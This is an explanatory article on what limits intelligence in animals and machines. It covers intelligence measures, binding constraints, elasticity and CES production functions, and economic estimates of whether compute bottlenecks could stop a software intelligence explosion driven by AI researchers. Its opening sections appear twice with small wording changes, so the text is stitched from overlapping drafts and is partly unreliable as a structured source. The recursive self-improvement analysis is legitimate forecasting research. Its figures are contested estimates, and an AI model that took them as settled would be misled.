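# What limits intelligence: compute, energy, data and development in animals and machines

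## What does it mean for something to limit intelligence?

Intelligent behaviour requires material resources. An animal's brain uses food, takes time to grow, and depends on what the animal senses and does. A computer program that learns uses processors, electricity and a supply of examples. Researchers who study the limits of intelligence ask which of these is scarce in a given brain or machine, and how much having more of it would improve performance. They often consider four factors, which are the amount of computation, the flow of energy, the kinds of data or experience a system learns from, and how it develops.

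Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) are divided on the question. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) describes the dominant research programme of the past decade as a bet that larger models, more data and more computation, perhaps with better designs, would bring machines close to general intelligence. Critics, including Bakshi, reply that machines would still lack some necessary properties at any scale. The two sides cannot settle this without first agreeing on what would count as more intelligence, and they disagree about that too.

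### Two measures of intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, take intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, a phrase that condenses some 70 earlier definitions. They then turn the phrase into a formula. An environment is anything that receives an agent's actions and sends back observations and a reward, which is a number. Chess is one environment and guessing coin tosses is another. The total reward in any environment can never exceed 1. The intelligence of an agent π is then

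Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where V is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment. The sum runs over every environment of this kind that a computer could in principle simulate. Simple environments count for more: one with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, one with a 20-bit description about a millionth. This is why Legg and Hutter rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a very crude learner that keeps a table of which action has paid best after each observation. Deep Blue excels in one complicated environment with a tiny weight and fails nearly everywhere else. The crude learner picks up some regularity almost anywhere.

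Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a given thing. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that a practical test is not easy to derive from it. Legg and Hutter justify the weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification, though it accepts their emphasis on performance across many environments. A forum post, *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources*, points out that a billion dollars would greatly increase a person's ability to achieve goals without making the person any smarter. The formula partly avoids this objection because it holds the environments fixed, and money is part of a person's environment. Processors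 are harder to classify because they are both a resource and part of the machine that thinks.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to scoring skill at all. A system may owe its skill to endless practice, or to knowledge that its builders put in, and neither says much about how it would handle something new. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it starts with and what it experiences into new skills. Each task contributes, roughly,

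skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the result is an average over a stated range of tasks. "Priors" means the share of the solution already present in the system at the start. "Experience" means information that is both relevant and new to the learner: if a quick learner has what it needs after ten lessons and a slow one after a hundred, Chollet counts ten lessons for the first and all hundred for the second.

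Generalization difficulty, a number between 0 and 1, measures how far a good solution to the test cases departs from the simplest rule that fits the training cases. Suppose a program sees that the point −0.75 is "false" and the point 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true, but it fails if the next point, −0.1, is also true. Chollet concludes that the shortest description of past data can prepare a program poorly for future data, which is in tension with Legg and Hutter's reliance on Occam's razor.

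For example, if two systems both reach a skill of 1 on a task of difficulty 0.5, but priors and experience add up to 0.5 for one and 2 for the other, the division gives the first a score of 1 and the second a score of 0.25.

A factor can therefore limit one measure but not another. Chollet's example is a program that plays a video game by lookup. It stores situations with good responses, and in a new situation it uses the response stored for the most similar old one. It plays badly with few stored examples but can reach any desired level of skill with enough of them, and the same method works for any game that can supply unlimited examples. So data limits the program's skill and, with enough games, its success across many tasks. But how far each stored example generalizes depends only on the rule for judging similarity. More data therefore doesn't make the program better at generalizing,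 and it increases the experience in the denominator. Raising the program's efficiency would require changing its learning rule.

Legg and Hutter's measure also penalizes inefficient learning, because an agent that learns slowly in one of their environments loses reward while it learns. The only experience the measure doesn't penalize is what the agent gathered beforehand, and modern AI systems have a great deal of that.

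Legg and Hutter rejected efficiency as part of the definition of intelligence. An earlier proposal had admitted only problems a computer can solve reasonably fast, and they replied that a machine able to go beyond those problems would surely be more intelligent. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole of intelligence reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition by performance may be so loose that existing systems pass trivially, while Chollet's approach, which he put into practice as a set of coloured-grid puzzles called ARC, may be so tight that it measures aptitude for one class of puzzle.

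I find no reason in these exchanges to drop either measure.

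## What does it mean for something to limit intelligence?

Intelligent behaviour requires material resources. An animal's brain uses food, takes time to grow, and depends on what the animal senses and does. A computer program that learns uses processors, electricity and examples. Researchers who study the limits of intelligence want to know which of these ingredients is scarce in a given brain or machine, and how much better that brain or machine would perform with more of it. The four ingredients that come up most often are the amount of computation, the flow of energy, the kinds of data or experience a system learns from, and how the system develops.

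Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what limits intelligence. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) describes the dominant research programme of the past decade as a bet that larger models, more data and more computation, perhaps with better designs, would bring machines close to general intelligence. Bakshi and other critics argue that scale alone would leave some necessary properties missing. The two sides cannot settle this without first agreeing on what would count as more intelligence.

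### Two measures of intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, take intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, a phrase that condenses some 70 earlier definitions. They then turn the phrase into a formula. An environment is anything that receives an agent's actions and sends back observations and a reward, which is a number. Chess is one environment and guessing coin tosses is another. The total reward in any environment can never exceed 1. The intelligence of an agent π is then

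Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where V is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment. The sum runs over every environment of this kind that a computer could in principle simulate. Simple environments count for more: one with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, one with a 20-bit description about a millionth. This is why Legg and Hutter rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has paid best after each observation. Deep Blue excels in one complicated environment with a tiny weight and fails nearly everywhere else. The crude learner picks up some regularity almost anywhere.

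Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program that describes a given thing. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that it is not easy to derive a practical test from the definition. Legg and Hutter justify the weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification but accepts their emphasis on performance across many environments. A forum post, *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources*, points out that a billion dollars would greatly increase a person's ability to achieve goals without making the person any more intelligent. This objection has less force against the formula, because money is part of a person's environment and the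 formula holds the environments fixed. Processors are a harder case because they are both a resource and part of the machine that thinks.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to scoring skill at all. A system may owe its skill to endless practice, or to knowledge that its builders put in, and neither is much guide to how it would handle something new. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it starts with and what it experiences into new skills. Each task contributes, roughly,

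skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the result is an average over a stated range of tasks. "Priors" means the share of the solution already present in the system at the start. "Experience" means information that is both relevant and new to the learner: if a quick learner has what it needs after ten lessons and a slow one after a hundred, Chollet counts ten lessons for the quick learner and all hundred for the slow one.

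Generalization difficulty is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far a good solution to the test cases departs from the simplest rule that fits the training cases. For example, a program might be trained on two points, −0.75, labeled "false", and 0.15, labeled "true". One of the simplest rules that fits both is that positive numbers are true, but this rule fails on the test point −0.1, which is also true. Chollet concludes that the shortest description of past data can prepare a system poorly for future cases, which is hard to reconcile with Legg and Hutter's reliance on Occam's razor.

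Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 1 on a task of difficulty 0.5. If priors and experience add up to 0.5 for the first system and 2 for the second, the division gives the first a score of 1 and the second a score of 0.25.

A factor can therefore limit one measure but not the other. Chollet's example is a program that plays a video game by storing situations with good responses. In a new situation, it uses the response stored for the most similar old one. The program plays badly with few examples, but with enough of them it can reach any desired level of skill, and the same method works for any game that can supply unlimited examples. So data limits the program's skill and, given enough games, its success over many tasks. But more data leaves it just as poor at generalizing, because the range of new situations each example covers depends only on the rule for judging similarity. Raising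 the program's efficiency would require changing its learning rule.

An agent that learns slowly inside one of Legg and Hutter's environments loses reward while it learns, so learning inefficiently lowers its score on their measure too. The measure leaves out only the experience an agent gathered beforehand, and modern AI systems start with a great deal of it.

Legg and Hutter rejected efficiency as part of the definition of intelligence. An earlier proposal had admitted only problems that a computer can solve reasonably fast, and they replied that a machine able to go beyond those problems would surely be more intelligent. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) grants that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that all of intelligence reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition by performance may be so loose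 that existing systems pass trivially, while Chollet's approach, which he put into practice as a set of coloured-grid puzzles called ARC, may be so tight that it measures aptitude for one class of puzzle. Both measures remain usable despite these objections, but for different purposes. *Intelligence Primer* (2025) asks whether intelligence does "more with less, or more with more", and leans towards less. An engineer who needs a working product may reasonably prefer a system that does more with more resources.

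### Binding constraints, enabling factors and correlates

A factor is the binding constraint if increasing it alone would raise performance, while increasing the others would do little. In one of Legg and Hutter's toy environments, an agent can move up or down, and it earns a reward whenever its move differs from its previous one. A crude agent that relies on a table cannot learn to alternate, because the table does not record its last move. More practice or a faster processor would not help, but one more step of memory would let it succeed. In another environment, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and collect a much larger one on the next turn by sliding down. Extra memory does not help here, because the agent has to work out two rewards ahead instead of one, which takes more calculation per move. The binding constraint therefore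 depends on the task and on what the system already has.

Practice still matters in both games, since without it the table stays empty. It is an enabling factor because performance depends on having enough of it, but any more makes no difference. A mere correlate rises and falls with performance without affecting it. For example, a data centre gives off more heat the more it computes, so its heat output may well track the quality of the AI models trained there, but heating the building would not improve the models.

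We can tell these limits apart by changing one factor and holding the others fixed, but they rarely vary alone outside experiments. Animals with larger brains also tend to have different diets, bodies and childhoods, and the firms with the most processors tend to have the most data. Several constraints can also bind at once, because plenty of one input may partly make up for a shortage of another. Economists call the ease of replacing one input with another the elasticity of substitution.

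### How a neural network is trained and used

Most current AI systems are neural networks, and much of the evidence about limits comes from training them. A neural network is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The input is turned into numbers, which pass through layers of multiplications and additions with the parameters to produce an output. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Bakshi cites it for its ability to pick up a task from a few examples.

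A language model takes in text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Its parameters start out random, so its first predictions are useless. During training, the network processes a stretch of real text and assigns a probability of, say, 0.20 to the token that actually came next. The training program converts this probability into an error, its negative natural logarithm, which here is 1.61. It then works backwards through the calculation to find whether a slightly higher or lower value of each parameter would have reduced the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly in that direction. If the probability rises to 0.25 the next time, the error falls to 1.39. Repeating this process over billions or trillions of tokens is called pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. Developers usually follow it with further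 stages, in which the model learns from written demonstrations, people's ratings of its answers, or tasks with checkable results.

Inference is the use of the trained model, normally with its parameters fixed. The model produces one token, adds it to the text, and runs again to produce the next. A model that "reasons" before answering produces many intermediate tokens, each of which requires computation.

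The unit of computation here is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers (the format in which computers hold numbers with a fractional part). As a rule of thumb, running a simple network of this kind takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about three times as much because of the backward calculation. Training 175 billion parameters therefore takes roughly a trillion FLOP per token, or about 3 × 10^23 FLOP for the full 300 billion tokens. Processor speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A processor that manages 10^15 FLOP/s would need ten years for this run, and a thousand of them running without pause would need about four days.

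### Four factors on three timescales

Computation can be measured as a total in FLOP or a rate in FLOP/s. A brain does no floating-point arithmetic, so any such figure for a brain is an estimate of the computation a computer would need to imitate it. Energy can be measured as a total in joules or a rate in watts (joules per second).

Data should be described by both its amount and its modality, which is the kind of data or sense involved, such as text, images, sound, touch or action. Amounts are hard to compare across modalities. An hour of video contains far more bits than an hour of reading, but much of the video repeats. Modality also affects how fast a learner learns. Legg and Hutter note that rats learn some relationships much more easily through smell than through other senses. Testing them only by sight would therefore underrate their intelligence.

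Developmental process has no unit of measurement, so researchers describe it by the order in which experience arrives, the role of the learner's own actions, and who sets the tasks. It can in principle be separated from data. For example, two networks could receive the same million photographs, one in random order and the other in the order an infant saw them. Training can run bottom-up, from raw sensory input and the system's own actions, as the computer-vision researcher Alexei Efros advocates, or top-down, from texts, labels and tasks produced by humans.

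Each factor acts on three timescales.

| | Evolution or design | A lifetime or a training run | The moment of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Size and wiring of the brain; architecture of the network | Years of changes in neural connections; FLOP spent on training | Neural activity during a decision; inference compute |
| Energy | Food that lets a lineage afford a brain; the power budget of a chip | Joules used while growing up; joules used in training | Watts used while thinking; watts used while answering |
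| Data | Conditions that shaped the species; knowledge built in by engineers | Sensory experience; training tokens | What is in view; the text the user supplies |
| Development | Natural selection; trial and error by engineers | Stages of childhood; stages of training | Little direct effect |

Hochberg (2024), in *A Theory of Intelligences*, makes a similar separation among the pursuit of a goal, change over a lifetime, and evolution. Limits from different timescales can offset one another. Hochberg notes that older people hold less in working memory and process information more slowly, but rely more on knowledge they accumulated earlier. Other limits go back to evolution. People are nearly optimal at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, a task close to ordinary navigation. Chollet reports that when people are asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than one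 of the simplest mechanical rules.

Many comparisons between brains and models go wrong because they compare the resources one uses while acting with those the other uses while learning. For example, the usual figure for the human brain, about 20 watts, is the power it uses while acting, whereas the figure for a training run is the total energy used over weeks or months. The equivalent total for the brain is the energy it uses over the years of learning, about 1.3 × 10^10 joules (3,500 kilowatt-hours) for the first twenty. The proper counterpart of the 20 watts is the power a trained model uses while answering. Even then a difference remains, because developers can copy a trained model and spread the energy used in training over millions of users, while every child has to learn from the start.

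A child hears far fewer words than a large language model reads, but the child also starts with some innate knowledge, so the difference in word count does not show that the child learns far more from each word. Chollet lists several things that are probably innate, including a sense of what an object is, an expectation that other agents have goals, and a basic grasp of number. A network that starts with random parameters has to get the equivalent from its training data, so pretraining may stand in for some of evolution as well as some of childhood learning. There is no agreed method for dividing it between the two. Chollet recommends comparing only systems that can learn the same tasks, reach the same level of skill and start with similar priors, and then counting the experience each needs. Few comparisons of a person with a language model meet these conditions.

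### Other ways of listing the constraints

The four factors were chosen for convenience, and recent authors divide the subject differently. Bakshi (July 2026) merges thirty candidates into twenty-three constraints in eight clusters. Each constraint must apply to any general intelligence, not just humans. It must also be independent of the others, belong to its own level of description, and have support from at least two research traditions. The list includes causal reasoning, having a body, the transmission of culture, and the capacity to deal with other agents' private information and conflicting interests.

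Bakshi's list omits energy, computation and data because it defines a constraint as a property that a system must have, though Bakshi does ask whether their scarcity constrains intelligence as biological limits once shaped human thought. In the terms used above, the listed properties are proposed enabling factors, and researchers cannot increase causal reasoning by ten per cent and observe the result. Showing that a property is necessary is also hard when humans are the only available example of general intelligence. Bakshi acknowledges this problem and responds with argument, examining six of the constraints in depth and calling the other seventeen candidates. A defender of scale could accept the whole list and still maintain that enough computation and the right data would produce every property on it. Bakshi disagrees, and offers five predictions with benchmarks that could show that the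 defender is right.

*Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026), a research agenda from February of that year, takes a more quantitative approach. It describes an agent by its senses, possible actions, energy, timescale and memory, and observes that two systems can perform equally well with quite different combinations of these. In Csaky's formal model, an agent earns a reward for improving its predictions and incurs penalties for observing, acting, computing and remembering. Such an agent should relax whichever bottleneck most improves its future learning, after accounting for the resources this requires. This resembles the search for a binding constraint, except that the agent conducts the search itself.

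Most of Csaky's dimensions map easily onto the four factors. Senses and actions determine what data an agent can get, energy is on both lists, and timescale applies to all four factors. Memory fits badly because it is partly a matter of hardware and partly a matter of what a learner retains of its experience. In Legg and Hutter's game of alternating moves, memory was the only thing that limited the agent, and counting FLOP, joules and tokens would not have revealed this.

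## How can one find out which factor is binding?

The most direct test is to raise one input, hold the others fixed, and see whether performance improves. An engineer might train a network on one million photographs and then train a fresh copy on two million. If the second network recognizes objects much better, data was limiting the first. If it does no better, either some other input was limiting or the task left no room for improvement. To keep compute fixed, the engineer has to show the second network each photograph half as often. Otherwise it would also get twice as much computation, and the engineer couldn't tell whether data or compute caused an improvement.

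A null result doesn't prove that an input is useless. When two inputs are both scarce, raising either one alone may do little while raising both does a lot.

### Elasticity

Economists measure how strongly an output responds to an input by its elasticity. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define this as the percentage by which the output changes when the input rises by 1 per cent and everything else stays the same. In symbols, for an output Y and an input X,

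ε = (∂Y/∂X) × (X/Y)

If Y grows as the square root of X, the elasticity is 0.5 at every value of X. A binding constraint has a high elasticity, and the other inputs have elasticities near zero.

Intelligence has no natural unit, so the value of any single elasticity depends on the scale chosen. For example, 1 per cent more data might raise a test score by 0.2 per cent, and 1 per cent more compute might raise it by 0.4 per cent. If the examiner reports the square of the score instead, the same improvements become 0.4 and 0.8 per cent. Both elasticities have doubled without any change in the system, but their ratio is still 2.

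The ratio of the two elasticities does not change under any smooth rescaling that keeps scores in the same order. If the new score is g(Y), the chain rule gives each elasticity an extra factor of g′(Y) × Y / g(Y). This factor is the same for both inputs, so it cancels in the ratio.

Cunningham and colleagues face this problem with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. They define capability as e raised to the power of the index, and estimate that 1 per cent more training compute raises capability by about 6.5 per cent. If they had first divided the index by ten, the same data would have given about 0.65 per cent. Tadepalli (2026) has the same problem with the "level of AI technology" in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, and so estimates only ratios of elasticities.

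The claim that doubling compute makes a system 20 per cent more intelligent means little unless the scale is specified. The claim that compute matters twice as much as data can be true on every rescaling of one test but false on a different test. Chollet's measure and Legg and Hutter's rank some systems in opposite orders, so neither is a rescaling of the other, and the binding factor may differ between them.

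Developmental process has no elasticity at all, since it has no unit, and researchers can only compare one order of training with another.

### Complements and substitutes

Elasticities describe small changes. To predict what happens when one input becomes abundant and another doesn't, we also need to know how well the first can replace the second. The usual tool is the production function with constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. For two inputs K and L it is

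Y = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here a is the weight on K, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. The inputs are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. Like the ratio of elasticities, σ doesn't depend on how one scores performance, because it describes which combinations of inputs give equal performance.

The formula has three special cases. As σ falls to 0, output approaches the scarcer input, as when each bicycle frame needs its own pair of wheels. At σ = 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, K^a × L^(1−a). As σ grows without limit, output approaches a weighted average of the inputs, so a unit of one can always replace a fixed amount of the other.

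Let the two inputs have equal weight and start at 1, so that output is also 1. Then raise L and leave K alone:

| σ | Output when L = 10 | Output when L = 100 | Ceiling as L grows forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (scarcer input rules) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | none |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 5.5 | 50.5 | none |

Raising L alone can increase output without limit if the factors are substitutes, but only up to a limit if they are complements. Even with substitutes, at σ = 2, a hundredfold rise in L gives only a thirtyfold rise in output.

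The value of σ also determines which input is binding after the change. At the start, both inputs have an elasticity of 0.5. Once L has reached 10, at σ = 0.5 the elasticity of K is 0.91 and that of L is only 0.09, so K is the binding constraint. At σ = 2 the elasticities are 0.24 for K and 0.76 for L, so a given percentage increase in L, the abundant input, still raises output more than the same percentage increase in K.

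### Sources of evidence

Controlled experiments provide the cleanest evidence because the researcher decides what varies. Many such experiments together can yield a scaling law. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) uses a scaling law for computer vision to calculate the elasticity of performance with respect to data, compute and parameters, and the elasticity of substitution between each pair. For nearly all the small and medium-sized systems it covers, the three elasticities of performance add up to less than 1, which the paper interprets as diminishing returns to scale. This sum depends on how performance is measured, so the ratios between the elasticities are more reliable.

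A company cannot train its largest model fifty times with different mixes of inputs, and results from small models may not hold for large ones. Experimentally varying a child's inputs would often be unethical, so some researchers instead train machines on the kind of input an infant receives.

An ablation removes a component and measures the damage. This works well for showing that a component is necessary in a given system, but poorly for finding out what is scarce. In the CES formula with σ at 1 or below, setting either input to zero brings output to zero, so complete removal makes every input look equally important, even one the system has far too much of. Ablation can also make important components look useless. If two components do the same job, removing either one alone does no harm. Partial removal is more informative, since a 10 per cent cut in an abundant input should hardly matter.

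Events outside anyone's control can sometimes serve as experiments. A trade restriction, for example, may cut off a company's supply of processors while its staff and data stay the same. But the company may respond by assigning its best engineers to reduce compute use, or by buying more data, and then the comparison no longer isolates the effect of processors.

Comparisons across systems are the easiest evidence to collect, but their main weakness is that the inputs tend to grow together. In the worked example, if both K and L rise from 1 to 10, output rises to 10 whatever σ is, so all five rows of the table would fit the observations perfectly. Separate elasticities are also impossible to identify from such data. If two inputs always double together and output rises by 41 per cent each time, their elasticities add up to about 0.5, but either input could account for all of that or each for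 0.25. More observations of the same kind don't help, because each gives the same sum. Only cases in which one input moves without the other can distinguish these possibilities, and if such cases are rare, a small error in measuring them can change the answer completely.

How a company divides its spending gives indirect evidence of which factor is binding. A company that wants to spend as little as possible on a given output should shift money between inputs until an extra dollar buys the same improvement from each. Cunningham and colleagues show that, if doubling every input doubles output, each input's share of spending then equals its elasticity. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which would put the elasticity for labour near one third. But spending reflects only what the company believes an extra researcher is worth,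 and it may be wrong.

Price changes can also reveal σ. If compute becomes cheaper relative to staff, companies will use more compute per employee, and the size of the increase depends on how well compute can do the work of people. In the literature cited here, only one published estimate for AI research uses this method, and it illustrates most of the difficulties above.

### Compute and labour in AI research

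*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines what would happen if AI systems could replace human AI researchers. Better algorithms would let a company run more of these artificial researchers on the same processors, and the added researchers could find still better algorithms. Some people expect this loop to accelerate without new hardware, which they call a software intelligence explosion. The main objection is that researchers have to test their ideas, which takes compute.

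In the model, the quality of algorithms A improves at the rate

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

where K is research compute, L is cognitive labour from people or machines, and F is a CES function. The constant θ sets the overall pace, and λ (at most 1) allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects new progress. Proportional improvements become harder to find when φ is below 1, and easier when it is above 1.

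Suppose machines now supply the labour, so that L grows with A while K stays fixed. The condition for explosive growth then depends on whether σ is below or above 1. If σ is below 1, F has a ceiling, and explosive growth requires φ to exceed 1. But if φ exceeded 1, human researchers alone would have been enough to start an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, explosive growth requires only that φ + λ > 1, which earlier estimates leave open.

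To estimate it, Whitfill and Wu assume that laboratories choose the cheapest mix of compute and staff for the research they want to do. This implies

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where w is the wage and r the price of compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute and laboratories respond by using four times as much compute per employee, σ is 2. If they use only 20 per cent more, σ is about 0.26.

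The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one firm in one year. Headcounts come from a commercial database that doesn't separate researchers from sales or office staff. Some of the wage data come from the financial statements of DeepMind and OpenAI, and the rest come from job advertisements, salary websites and similar sources. The price of compute is the rental price of the processors each firm was probably using.

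Research compute was the hardest quantity to obtain, because laboratories don't publish it. Whitfill and Wu added up Epoch AI's estimates of the compute used to train each firm's notable models in each year. They then divided the totals for all four firms in every year by three, because the news site The Information had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024.

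The first version of their estimate gives σ = 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would make compute and labour strong substitutes. The second version replaces research compute with the number of experiments a laboratory could run near the size of its largest models, and gives σ = −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, where the two inputs are perfect complements.

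The two versions disagree because one measures the price of compute per FLOP and the other measures it per experiment. The price of a FLOP fell dramatically compared with wages, and laboratories increased compute per employee more than in proportion, as firms do when compute can replace labour. But the largest models also grew, so an experiment of comparable relative size needed far more FLOP each year, and the price of the compute for it rose faster than wages. Laboratories didn't replace experiments with staff on any large scale, which suggests that they couldn't.

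The equation for the second version is

ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) × ln(T)

where T is training compute. Since K is simply T divided by three, the same numbers appear on both sides. This may be one reason why the equation fits so well, accounting for 98 per cent of the variation. It also means that the number of possible frontier-sized experiments, which is proportional to K/T, never changes in the data. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

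Whether the ratio stayed constant matters more than whether it was one third. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and 90 per cent to experiments. That is nine to one in the opposite direction, though the two sources may well define research and training differently. If the true ratio had been nine in every year, the estimates of σ would be the same, because multiplying K by a fixed number only shifts the constant. But if the ratio changed as the laboratories grew from small research groups into large companies, both estimates could be wrong.

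Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different subsets and methods:

| Variation | σ with research compute | σ with frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used as an instrument | 2.77 | 0.13 |

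The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but I would not go that far for the first column. The value of 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold between complements and substitutes, and with a standard error of 0.10 it is consistent with both. The estimate from 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so it is also consistent with both. The values in the second column vary less, but they all depend on assuming a fixed ratio.

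The last row reports an attempt at a natural experiment. Some hidden change, such as researchers becoming better at using processors, might raise both their wages and their use of compute, which would look like substitution. Whitfill and Wu therefore used only the variation in relative prices that could be predicted from local wages for skilled workers. General wages in London or San Francisco should affect an AI laboratory's choice of inputs only through what it pays its staff. The correction hardly changes the first estimate, but it cannot fix the problems in the compute data.

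Neither version is clearly right. The first has better data, but if it were correctly specified, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the coefficient on relative prices, which instead fell from 2.58 to about zero. This counts against the first version but doesn't establish the second, since both could be wrong. The inputs also grew together for most of the decade, as laboratories hired staff and scaled up training at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

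### The dispute over a compute ceiling

Before this estimate appeared, people who doubted a software intelligence explosion had to borrow σ from other industries. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites Oberfield and Raval's range of 0.5 to 0.7 for capital and labour in the United States. Researchers at Epoch AI applied the value of 0.7 to AI research. With equal weights on labour and compute, this value implies that unlimited labour and fixed compute could make algorithms improve only about five times as fast as today.

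Tom Davidson examined this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He calls it the best objection to such an explosion but doubts that figures from manufacturing apply. Economists typically observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by a factor of about two, whereas here it would change by many orders of magnitude. Their data cover increases in the number of workers, not in how fast workers think or how good their ideas are. Estimates over longer periods also tend to find inputs easier to substitute, perhaps because firms need time to reorganize around whatever has become plentiful. Davidson suggests that fast artificial researchers could reorganize in days or weeks.

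Davidson also works backwards from the ceiling. Abundant labour could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimize every piece of software involved, so he finds a ceiling below ten times the present speed implausible. He therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0, which corresponds to σ between 0.83 and 1. At ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 32 times the present speed. The argument rests on his judgement of what researchers could do, and he concedes that a sceptic can accept a low ceiling.

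Davidson says the choice of ρ within his range makes little difference early on. The formula supports this only loosely. If labour grows a thousandfold, progress becomes about 10 times as fast at ρ = −0.2 and 32 times as fast at ρ = 0. If labour grows a hundred-thousandfold, progress becomes about 20 and 316 times as fast, respectively. Forethought's note gives an overall chance of 10 to 40 per cent that effective training compute could rise by a factor of 100,000 in under a year without more hardware.

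Other critics object to the CES formula itself. It treats its inputs symmetrically, so if a shortage of compute can limit progress, a shortage of labour can too. By their rough estimate, the compute available for AI experiments grew at least ten thousand times more than research labour in the thirteen years to 2025. If the two had started with equal elasticities and σ were 0.7, labour's elasticity would now be about 50 times that of compute. Laboratories should then be spending nearly all their money on people, but they spend heavily on both. This is a strong argument against low substitutability between labour and raw compute, though it has less force if the scarce input is the number of frontier-sized experiments, which hasn't grown in the same way.

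Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether AI researchers have to experiment near the size of the latest model. If they can experiment at a fixed level of capability instead, better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same processors can run more of them. Both inputs to F in Whitfill and Wu's equation would then grow in proportion to A. Since F doubles when both inputs double, growth becomes explosive whenever φ + λ exceeds 1, even if the inputs are perfect complements. The ceiling returns if experiments have to be near the size of the latest model, because a company that uses better algorithms to train a more capable model can run no more experiments at that new size than it could at the old one.

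Davidson thinks that researchers can learn from experiments ever smaller relative to the frontier. He points out that training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute over the past decade, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet progress in algorithms did not slow down. This is some evidence for his view, but the number of researchers also grew over that period and could have offset the loss. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, also thinks much depends on whether the most important improvements show up in small models or need a lot of compute to demonstrate.

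Cunningham and colleagues are sceptical of choosing any formula because, they argue, nobody yet understands how people, AI systems and experimental compute combine in research. They prefer to measure the elasticities that hold at present. In their model, progress accelerates by itself if one more point on the Epoch index raises research effort by at least 15 per cent. This threshold is 1 divided by the 6.5 mentioned earlier, with the return to research effort set at 1. Rescaling capability would change both numbers but not their product.

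Anthropic's engineers reported that its Claude models made them four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Spread over the 16 index points gained since early 2025, that figure comes to 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold, though Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to be rising. This approach doesn't require knowing σ, but it is little help in estimating how long an acceleration would last once compute became scarce.

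Tadepalli keeps the CES form but applies it to the many tasks that make up AI research. An explosion requires fast enough growth in both the share of tasks that AI can perform and its efficiency, meaning the work it gets out of each unit of compute on tasks it already performs. Tadepalli divides each rate of progress by the growth of research input, and both ratios have to exceed 1. The central estimates are 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. In simulations that varied all the uncertain quantities, efficiency was the slower of the two in 80 per cent of cases, and both conditions held in 49 per cent. Tadepalli cautions that the 49 per cent figure is not a probability.

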